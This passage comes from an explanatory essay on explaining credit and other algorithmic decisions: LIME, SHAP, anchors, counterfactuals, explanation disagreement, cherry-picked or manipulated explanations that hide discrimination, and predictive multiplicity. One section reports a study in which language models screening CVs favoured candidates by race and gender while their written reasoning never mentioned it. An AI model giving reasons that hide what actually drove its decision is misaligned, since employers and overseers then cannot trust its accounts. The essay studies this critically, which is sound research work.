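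Unreadable models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the TabArena ranking as of autumn 2026, which uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. Tuned additive models score 1,254, a popular tree-based method 1,411, and the leader 1,957. The leader is one of a new class of neural networks that learn from huge numbers of tables and then predict on a new one without further training. Its 703-point lead over the additive model implies that it would beat that model on about 98% of tasks. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, but the ranking also compares errors. On average across all 51 tasks, the error of the best method for each task was 21% lower than the additive model's. In the 2025 results, the corresponding figure for the three credit tasks was only 1% to 2%. Erickson and colleagues ran those tasks before the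 newest networks existed, so the gap in credit may have grown.

Studies of single applications disagree too:

- *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) matched an unreadable model on loans from the Lending Club platform with a readable one that used only a few of the features.
- In heart-disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an AUC of 0.843 for the additive model and 0.844 for one of the new networks. The additive model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, and the network took over 19 minutes.
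- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, 0.900 against 0.917, and suggests keeping the black box and explaining it.
- In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a system for allocating donated kidneys settled 93.5% of cases with readable rules, but its decisions cost 9.1% more on average than the black box's. (The measure of cost is a weighting of the mistakes.)

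So "myth" is too strong as a general verdict, though the published figures suggest it is close to right for lending. A firm's report that it tried one readable model and found it inadequate is also weak evidence that others would fail. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes/no predictions.

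### LIME

Suppose the lender keeps its unreadable model and wants to explain one refusal. LIME, the 2016 method that revealed the snow in the husky example, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes altered copies of the applicant's record, gets the model's score for each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it looks for the simple formula g, usually a short weighted sum, that minimises

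Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered records z. The model's own score is f(z), the closeness weight is π(z), and the penalty for using too many features is Ω(g). The applicant sees the weights in g.

With two yes/no features, there are only four possible records. If all four count equally, the best fit to the lender's model is 0.15 + 0.4A + 0.3B, which is the earlier scorecard divided by 100. The same formula can thus be the rule the lender decides by, or an approximation the lender shows the applicant while deciding by something else.

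The fit usually gives more weight to records closer to hers. If a record that differs from hers in one feature counts 1/9 as much as her own, and a record that differs in both counts 1/81 as much, the best fit becomes 0.182 + 0.32A + 0.38B. Credit history now weighs more than income, the reverse of the earlier fit. Neither fit is wrong, because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and someone has to choose the size.

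A single weight per feature also can't show when a decision depends on features in combination. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives the example of someone who takes a creature with six legs and four wings for a bee, and will accept that it is a spider only if it turns out to have eight legs and no wings. It makes little sense to ask whether the belief depends on the legs or the wings. The paper compares explanations based on such weights to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well as long as they know where it breaks down. An applicant who receives two weights in a letter doesn't know where they stop being reliable.

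### SHAP

SHAP, from 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. SHAP measures a feature's contribution by comparing the expected score with and without knowledge of that feature. This difference depends on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed.

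Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the contribution of feature j out of d features:

Φⱼ = Σ [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J ∪ j) − v(J)]

J runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of features in J. v(J) is the average score when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population.

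For the refused applicant, A is yes and B is no. Suppose that half of all applicants have a stable income, half have a long credit history, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. We need to work out four values of v.

| Known about the applicant | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 4 | 0.5 |
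| stable income | (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 | 0.7 |
| no long credit history | (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.35 |
| both | her own score | 0.5 |

With two features, the factorials give each comparison a weight of one half. Learning first that she has a stable income raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2. Learning it second, after the missing history, raises it from 0.35 to 0.5, a gain of 0.15. The contribution of income is

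½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.15 = +0.175

Learning first that she lacks a long history lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.35, and learning it second lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5. The contribution of the missing history is

½ × (−0.15) + ½ × (−0.2) = −0.175

SHAP contributions always add up to the applicant's score minus the average. Here that is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the two contributions cancel out. The lender still refused her because it requires a score above 0.6. SHAP explains the difference between her score and the average, but its calculation doesn't include the lender's threshold.

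The lender could also compare her with the people it approves, who all have a stable income and a credit history and score 0.9. Whichever feature is considered first, her income leaves the expected score unchanged, because the approved applicants have stable incomes too, and her missing history lowers it to 0.5. Income now contributes nothing and the missing history contributes −0.4. The leading factor in a refusal can therefore change with the comparison group, while the applicant's record and the model stay the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about real credit models. A comparison with approved applicants seems closer to what a refused person wants to know, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

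With twenty features, a full calculation would need v for over a million sets, so programs either estimate the contributions from a sample or use the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

An anchor is a rule about the applicant's features that is enough, or nearly enough, to determine the decision. Its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant, and its coverage is the share of all people who satisfy it. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions until the precision reaches a set level, such as 95%. Among the rules that reach that level, it looks for the one with the highest coverage.

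For the refused applicant, the empty rule has a precision of 75%, since the lender refuses three of the four kinds. Adding "has a stable income" lowers the precision to 50%. Adding "has no long credit history" instead raises it to 100%, with a coverage of 50%. A rule with both conditions would also have a precision of 100% but would cover only 25% of applicants. The anchor is therefore "has no long credit history", which leads to refusal whatever the applicant's income.

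A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. If x₀ is the applicant's record and c(x) is the decision on a record x, the task is to find the change v with the smallest size ‖v‖ such that

c(x₀ + v) ≠ c(x₀)

In the invented case, removing the stable income lowers the score to 0.2, which is still a refusal. Adding a long credit history raises it to 0.9, which is an approval. The lender could tell the applicant, "With a long credit history, you would have got the loan."

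Features come in different units, so someone has to decide whether a year of credit history is a bigger change than $1,000 of debt. Rudin objects that the answer differs from person to person, while the program uses one measure for everybody. Günther and colleagues note that programs also tend to search by rules of thumb, so the change they find would alter the decision but may not be the smallest one that would.

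### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score respond to each feature for people like her? | 0.32 for income and 0.38 for credit history (narrow neighbourhood) |
| SHAP | How much did each feature move her score away from the average? | +0.175 for income, −0.175 for the missing history |
| Anchor | Which of her features sufficed for the result? | No long credit history |
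| Counterfactual | What change would have altered the result? | A long credit history, for a score of 0.9 |

All four answers describe this small model correctly, though whether such answers are correct for large models is disputed. None of them explains why a long credit history should matter so much, and the methods cannot show why. If B again stood for applying before noon, every number in the table would stay the same. SHAP would assign −0.175 to an afternoon application, and the counterfactual change would be applying in the morning. The calculations use the model's scores and the distribution of the features, which are identical for the sensible rule and the absurd one.

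Readable models have the same limitation, so both approaches address inscrutability but not nonintuitiveness. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly conclude that local approximations give no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Łukasz Górski (2026) argues that someone refused a loan needs both a technical explanation and a justification based on legal, procedural and social norms. The technical explanation can still supply facts for a challenge. If it shows that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal, a borrower who knows of a norm against age discrimination can cite that figure.

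### Recourse

Counterfactual explanations appeal to lenders and applicants partly because they sound like advice, but applicants often can't act on them. In Górski's example, a bank would have approved the borrower if he had been 50 or younger, and he can't change his age. Methods for recourse therefore restrict the search to things that people can change. This borrower, for example, might get the loan if he cancelled his credit cards.

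This is useful to someone who mainly wants the loan, but how easy the advice is to follow is unrelated to how good the rule is. The applicant has perfect recourse under the rule about applying before noon, since she only needs to come back the next morning. The rule about credit history is much easier to defend, but she may have to wait years to meet it. A regulator who judged lenders by the recourse they offered would therefore prefer the noon rule, even though it is absurd.

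Recourse also shifts the burden to the person refused. The lender made the rule, but the applicant has to make changes to meet it, at her own expense and with no assurance that the rule will still apply when she has finished. If the lender's files lack her ten years of credit history abroad, she needs the lender to correct them. If she instead followed the advice to build up a long credit history, she would spend years making up for the lender's omission. The burden is heaviest for people with little money or time, who have the fewest ways to change their features.

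The objection is weaker when the rule is sound. If large debts make default more likely, it is reasonable to expect a borrower to pay some of them off before borrowing more, and telling her so helps her. Rudin makes a related point about gaming, that a well-designed credit score should rise only when a person becomes more creditworthy. Cancelling the credit cards is fair advice if it makes the borrower more likely to repay. If it changes only the score, he has given up his cards for nothing and the lender has taken on a risk it would have refused the day before. The advice is the same in both cases, so he can't tell from it whether cancelling the cards will make him more likely to repay.

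## How much can an explanation prove about a model?

A loan refusal letter explains one decision, but people use it to draw conclusions about other cases. An applicant who reads that a long credit history would have got her the loan may tell a friend with a long history to apply. A regulator who reads a hundred letters and never sees gender mentioned may conclude that the lender's model ignores it. Whether these conclusions are safe depends on how many different models could have produced the same explanations.

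### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose a second invented lender uses the same two features and the same threshold of 0.6, but a different model.

| Stable income | Long credit history | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2, refuse | 0, refuse |
| yes | no | 0.5, refuse | 0.5, refuse |
| no | yes | 0.4, refuse | 0.8, approve |
| yes | yes | 0.9, approve | 0.7, approve |

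The refused applicant scores 0.5 with both lenders, and her SHAP values are the same. The second lender's average score is also 0.5. Adding her stable income first raises her expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, and adding it after her missing credit history raises it from 0.25 to 0.5. Income therefore contributes ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.25 = +0.175, and the same calculation gives −0.175 for the missing history. The counterfactual explanation is again that she would have got the loan with a long credit history.

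Yet the lenders treat other people differently. The second lender approves people with a long history and no stable income, whom the first refuses. Among people with a long history, it also takes 0.1 off the score of anyone with a stable income, which would be hard to justify. The applicant can't discover either fact from her letter.

Her SHAP values do narrow down the possible models. Any model with her score and these SHAP values must score people with both features 0.7 higher than people with neither. But it could still give people with only a long history any score from 0.2 to 0.8. A LIME fit that counts all four records equally would distinguish the two lenders' models, because it gives income a weight of 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. This works only because the model has just two features. With twenty yes/no features, SHAP gives twenty numbers for a model that scores over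 a million kinds of applicant.

### When an explanation is informative

In a version of their paper dated November 2026, Günther and colleagues prove a general result about the idea that the two lenders illustrate. They represent what the applicant already knows about the model as a class F of functions it might be, such as all decision trees. Once she learns her score, she can discard every function that would have scored her differently, which leaves the class F_predict. Once she reads the explanation, she can also discard every function that would have led to a different explanation, which leaves F_explain.

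Discarding a few functions isn't enough, because the remaining ones might still allow every possible treatment of everybody else. Günther and colleagues therefore imagine drawing a random sample S of other people and compare the patterns of scores that each class could give them. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

Here F|S is the set of patterns that functions in F can produce on S. The condition means that there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern that was possible given her score alone. If an explanation is uninformative, every pattern possible before she read it remains possible afterwards.

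The gradient is a simple example. It lists how steeply the score changes with each feature at the applicant's position, and LIME computes a variant of it. If the applicant knows that the model is linear, she can work out the whole model from her score and the gradient. But if the model may also contain wiggles too small to change any score noticeably, the gradient at one point could be anything, so learning it rules out nothing.

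| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one of limited steepness | a function of limited steepness whose slope also changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
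| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the lender also reports the score at the counterfactual |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP holds because the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who match her exactly in at least one feature. If features such as income vary continuously, a random sample will contain nobody who matches her in this way. A deep enough tree can therefore give everyone in the sample any scores and still produce the right SHAP values for her.

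The additive models are surprising entries in the table, because people can read them and SHAP recovers the height of each of their curves at the applicant's position (measured from the curve's average). But if a curve may jump anywhere, little can be inferred about the rest of it from one height. A reader can see any jumps in the graphs but can't detect them from the SHAP values alone.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as any anchors among them don't overlap. The regulator's hundred letters are therefore no more informative in this sense than one. The results also hold when the lender is honest and the computations are exact.

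However, the theorem is about certainty, which is more than most readers need. A regulator with good reason to expect a fairly regular model could treat a hundred letters as evidence even if they rule nothing out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. They also assume that features vary continuously, whereas many entries in a credit file are yes/no answers or round numbers.

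However, the definition of "informative" is easy to satisfy. A tree of depth 30 can have about a billion endpoints, and SHAP still counts as informative for it. A lender could satisfy the definition by disclosing the depth of such a tree, which would give the applicant nothing she could use. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

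The guarantees in the table are more practical. "We refuse everyone without a long credit history" is an anchor without exceptions, and a single approved applicant with a short history would disprove it. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest, the lender also refuses everyone whose record is closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual is. The usual programs don't offer that guarantee, so an applicant who reads that she needed $5,000 more income might have been approved with $4,000 more.

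### When explanations disagree

People who doubt an explanation can compute another one by a different method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 American data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against it under another.

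Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated feature rankings. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features compared with 7 in COMPAS. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, so disagreement isn't inevitable. When data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either chose between them arbitrarily, for example by picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

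*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in credit risk. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. Owning a home, LIME's most important feature, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The two methods would therefore produce much the same letter if it listed ten factors, but not if it named only the main one.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that many of them compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. Disagreement is meaningful only if the methods share settings such as the comparison group and the way of altering records. This argument is mathematically correct, and it fits the way the refused applicant's SHAP values changed with the comparison group. But it helps only readers who know which quantity they are looking at. An applicant whose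 letter lists "main factors" would need to know what the lender compared her with, and why.

Explanations can also disagree when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 pairs. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two lists of features was below 0.5. Models of the same type tended to agree, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones because a linear model can't represent interactions between features. In one of the paper's examples, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

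Neither explanation in that example is wrong, since the models are different functions that reach the same decisions. But the main reason given in a letter can depend on which type of model the developer chose, even when both types would have made the same decision about everyone.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A developer debugging a model wants its explanations to be accurate, but a lender that expects a refused applicant to challenge the decision has less reason to want this. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable in cases like the lender's, where the parties have opposing interests.

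The lender wouldn't have to lie, because it could choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. It could also choose among accurate models whose boundaries between approval and refusal have different shapes. Bordt and colleagues explained a single prediction of a single model with four methods, and the results looked entirely different. They contrast this with a witness in court, whom we expect to tell the truth. For a complicated function, there is no unique truth about how much each feature contributed, so nobody can check the lender's explanation against it. Repeated dealings can keep people honest because those who give false reasons eventually lose trust, but a refused applicant may get only one letter from the lender.

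Counterfactual explanations leave the same room for choice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender that refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Several changes would have got her the loan, including these two:

- being a man and earning €28,000
- having a permanent job, earning €26,000 and being a year older

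If the lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it should give her the one about being a man, which changes two features instead of three. If it prefers the smallest distance after putting all features on a common scale, it should give her the one about the permanent job, which has a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Since both preferences are standard, the lender can pick the explanation that leaves out gender and afterwards announce the preference that ranks it first.

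Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect such selection, even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations vary so much in quality. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures. Requiring lenders to commit to a ranking before seeing any results would at least prevent the trick with the two preferences, although a lender could still pick a ranking it expected to be convenient.

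A developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with models that decided purely by race or gender, which the explanation methods LIME and SHAP correctly revealed. They then modified the models so that both methods mostly pointed to innocuous features, while the decisions on real people remained discriminatory. Both methods test a model on artificial records that often don't resemble any real person's, so the model can behave differently on those records than on real applicants.

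Two later papers reproduced the finding. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. They also found that multiplying the LIME and SHAP values together revealed the bias more reliably. But they tested this combination only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and a developer who knew about the combination could design a model to fool it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also reproduced the attack and proposed a quality score for explanations, AXE, that always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. AXE is more promising, but the researchers had built the models and so knew which explanation was correct.

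Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post hoc explanation methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reaches decisions fairly. This seems right, but finding unfairness is easier. If changing only the gender on a woman's record turns her refusal into an approval, the model is using gender, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it with two queries. An explanation that doesn't mention gender is much weaker evidence that the model ignores it, and nearly worthless if the lender chose the explanation.

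Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose that rather than explaining opaque models to the people who use them, experts should verify the models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would catch inaccurate models whose explanations sound reasonable. Verification is harder in lending, because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. An accurate prediction can also rest on a feature that the law forbids using.

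### Reasons that language models give

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also screen job applicants. Unlike a credit model, they can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before giving an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. When it discusses a candidate's experience, it seems to both explain and justify the decision. But the model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and the text may omit factors that influenced the decision.

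In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models versions of the same real CV that differed only in signals of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to offer an interview. The instructions warned against discrimination. In a simplified version of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

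Asking the models to write out their reasoning affected their decisions. With the company description alone, three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt added an instruction to select only the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and another language model, and found none.

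The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely because earlier research had suggested that models trained to reason may describe their reasoning more faithfully. In one setting, the model invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the demographic signal, but its reasoning contained no mention of this. Both versions of each CV listed the same qualifications, so the qualifications can't explain the different decisions, even if they sounded like sensible reasons. Chance variation between runs might explain some of the 63 reversals, but not a consistent gap in one direction.

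Karvonen and Marks suspect that the problem depends on the task. When a model needs its written steps to solve a difficult problem, those steps are more likely to show how it reached the answer. A model can screen a CV without them, and plausible reasons for either decision are easy to produce. The study shows that an employer can't rule out discrimination by reading the chain of thought, but it is a single study of a few models that newer ones have since replaced, so it doesn't show how often stated reasons mislead in general.

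Karvonen and Marks also examined activations, the numbers that a network computes internally on the way from input to output. They did this in four models with openly available weights. From a separate set of invented cases, they calculated the average activations for each of two groups, such as Black and white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race inside the model. They then changed each activation v to

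v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every candidate sits at the midpoint, whatever the CV indicates about race. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

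The correction also worked when the CVs contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Removing the race direction, which came from cases unrelated to these colleges, greatly reduced this preference. This suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, and not just responding to its prestige or location.

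Editing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading its stated reasons, because it tests whether changing an internal signal changes the decisions. But the researchers had to decide in advance to look for race and gender, and they had found the bias itself by comparing decisions on paired CVs. They also read the reasoning of commercial models but edited the activations of open ones, so they never compared a model's stated reasons with its own internal signals. A rejected candidate could do even less, since she normally sees neither the employer's instructions nor the model's activations.

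## Can the person affected show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who thinks her refusal was a mistake needs evidence that gives the lender a reason to change its decision. Advice on recourse doesn't provide any, because it doesn't address whether the refusal was a mistake. Contestability is the ability to challenge the decision as wrong and have it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should be enough, by the decision-maker's own standards, to reverse a decision. They argue that the usual explanations are not enough, but three other kinds of evidence can be.

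### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues compare what the lender actually decides with two ideals.

| Decision | The applicant gets the loan if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | she would repay it (y = 1) |
| Epistemically correct | the true repayment probability for people with her features exceeds the threshold (p(x) > τ) |
| Actual | the model's score for the features on file exceeds the threshold (p̂(x̃) > τ) |

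Suppose the refused applicant would have repaid. If 50% of people with her features repay, which is below the 60% threshold, the refusal was normatively wrong but epistemically correct. If 65% of them repay, it was wrong in both senses. "Normatively" is slightly misleading because it refers only to the lender's aim of lending to people who repay, which may or may not be a good aim.

A weaker finding is that the decision is "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model decides wrongly about some possible person whose features are close to the applicant's. Another is that the model is "somewhere inaccurate", meaning that it gives such a person the wrong score, even if all its decisions are right. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither finding gives the lender much reason to reverse its refusal.

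### What a suspicious explanation proves

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find mistakes by checking a model's rules against their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea under the favourable assumption that these intuitions are correct.

In one example, a decision tree trained on 1,000 German credit records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved her for 1,382. This conflicts with two sensible intuitions, that very similar applications should get the same decision (continuity) and that asking for more money shouldn't make approval easier (monotonicity). The tree was also a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

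Even so, the refusal may have been correct. The tree could have been right about 1,344 marks and wrong about 1,382. A slightly adapted version of one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 uses a single feature x, which runs from 0 to 1, and the true repayment probability is equal to x. The lender's model is

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

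An applicant with x = 0.2 scores 0.4, and the lender refuses her. At x = 0.26 she would have scored 0.52 and got the loan. She can fairly say that an applicant with x = 0.26 is so similar to her that both should get the same decision. But their true repayment probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so the lender should refuse both, and the model's mistake is to approve the other applicant.

A conflict with monotonicity is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. For someone with x = 0.6, the model's score falls as x rises. LIME would correctly report a negative weight, although the true relationship is positive. The scores are wrong, but everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7 still gets the right decision.

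The third kind of intuition is that certain facts are sufficient to settle a case. It can conflict with an anchor, which is a set of facts sufficient for the model's decision. In the same invented model, everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75 gets the loan, although anyone below 0.5 should be refused. The model is therefore wrong about people between 0.25 and 0.5, but it is right to approve an applicant at 0.55.

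That argument works only because the intuition doesn't cover the applicant herself. If she had a feature that was sufficient for approval, a refusal would be wrong, and she wouldn't need an anchor to show it. But it would be hard for her to prove that the feature was sufficient. For example, many people would say that a very high salary is sufficient, then change their minds when they heard about the applicant's debts.

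### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices when they train a model, including the type of model, its settings and the random seed. Other reasonable choices would have produced other models that predict about as well. Researchers call such a collection of models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. When these models disagree about one person, the disagreement is called predictive multiplicity.

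Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 65 of them refuse the applicant while 35 approve her. Only one of the two decisions is epistemically correct. If it is approval, 65 models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, 35 are. At least 35 are wrong in either case. Freiesleben and colleagues state this as a lower bound:

P(decision is epistemically incorrect) ≥ min{P(refuse), P(approve)}

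The probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from those the procedure could produce. The estimated bound here is 0.35, and it can never exceed 0.5.

The result assumes that the features on file are correct, that the lender has no good reason to think the model it used is better than the others, and that the 100 models are a random sample that the lender collected without regard to the applicant's features. With few models the estimate tends to be too low, and with a single model it is always zero. Even if all the models agree, they may be wrong, because they may have learned the same error from the same data.

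The bound concerns the error rate of a randomly drawn model, which is easy to confuse with the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. Suppose that for each of 1,000 applicants, 65% of the models refuse and 35% approve, and that refusal is the correct decision for 900 of the applicants. If the lender drew a model at random for each applicant, it would make about 380 errors, which satisfies the bound, but about 315 of them would be wrong approvals. Of the roughly 650 people refused, only about 65, or 10%, should have been approved.

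The split therefore shows that the procedure is unreliable for people like the applicant, but not that she was probably a good risk. It is a strong argument for reviewing her case and a weaker one for approving her. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that developers give the organisations using a model a way to measure how much models disagree about each person, so that a human can examine the cases where disagreement is high.

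A reviewer would also need the scores, because very different sets of scores can produce a split of 65 to 35. If the models all score her between 0.58 and 0.62, they agree that she is a borderline applicant. If their scores instead range from 0.2 to 0.9, the data provide little information about her.

### How often models disagree

Measured rates of conflicting predictions vary widely. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained small decision trees on the COMPAS reoffending data. Among 500 trees, about 48% of people received conflicting predictions. An exhaustive search found more than two million near-best trees, and the share rose to 52%. A person counted towards these percentages if even one tree disagreed with the rest. The search included trees that scored up to five points worse than the best one on a measure combining accuracy with simplicity.

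The best tree was right only about 65% of the time, so there were many cases on which models could disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that, in general, higher error rates give models more opportunities to disagree. In the medical models it studied, some patients' predictions depended only on a random seed.

Disagreement was less common in a study of Catalan prisons, which have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternative models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. For roughly 30% of these people, the models did not all give the same prediction. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same features.

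Singh and Castillo suspect that disagreement was low partly because they accepted only models that met extra conditions. Error rates had to be similar across groups, and progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. The amount of multiplicity thus depends on which models someone accepts as equally good.

How much disagreement a lender finds among models also depends on how it trains them. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the people had outcomes that no model could predict better than chance. They missed much of this uncertainty when they compared models trained on the same records, but found most of it when they compared 200 models trained on random resamples of the records. A lender that kept the same records and changed only the random seed could therefore truthfully report very little disagreement.

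An arbitrary score doesn't always lead to an arbitrary decision, because a person may make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models predicted each applicant's chance of admission and ranked it on a ten-point scale, and admissions officers saw one of the two ranks at random. The ranks differed for 73.2% of applicants. Among those applicants, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher rank and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

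This is reassuring, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, and a rise that large would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off, so the score had less influence than it would at a lender that refuses everyone below 0.6.

### Whether the lender had good grounds for its model

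A lender can reply that it didn't pick its model at random but chose the one that did best on held-back cases. That is a fair answer if the chosen model was much more accurate than the alternatives, but often the difference is small. Suppose two models give different predictions for 200 of 2,000 held-back borrowers, and the chosen model is correct for 105 of them and the other for 95. That makes the chosen model half a percentage point more accurate overall, but 200 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

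The lender might have other reasons for choosing its model, such as that it is easier to read or treats groups more equally. Those are good reasons, but they don't make the model more likely to be right about this applicant.

The lender could also train 100 models and follow the majority decision. It would then refuse the applicant, and another batch of 100 would almost certainly do the same, so the measured disagreement would nearly disappear. Combining models often improves accuracy, so the lender may have an honest reason to do it, but it would know no more about her than before.

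Other methods reduce disagreement by correcting the models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an algorithm called Reconcile, which finds groups of people whom two models score differently, checks against the data which model is further off, and adjusts that model. Afterward, the models were almost identical in all their predictions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that loses some accuracy to increase agreement. Reconcile uses evidence about who repays, so it gives the applicant a better answer than a majority vote does, although that evidence is about groups rather than about her.

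*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) uses nine credit datasets to study calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for example, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. Calibration reduced disagreement when the original scores were badly off, but could increase it when they were already accurate. There are several standard ways to calibrate, so an unscrupulous lender could pick the one that produces the decision it wants about a particular person. Overall performance would stay the same, and every step would look legitimate.

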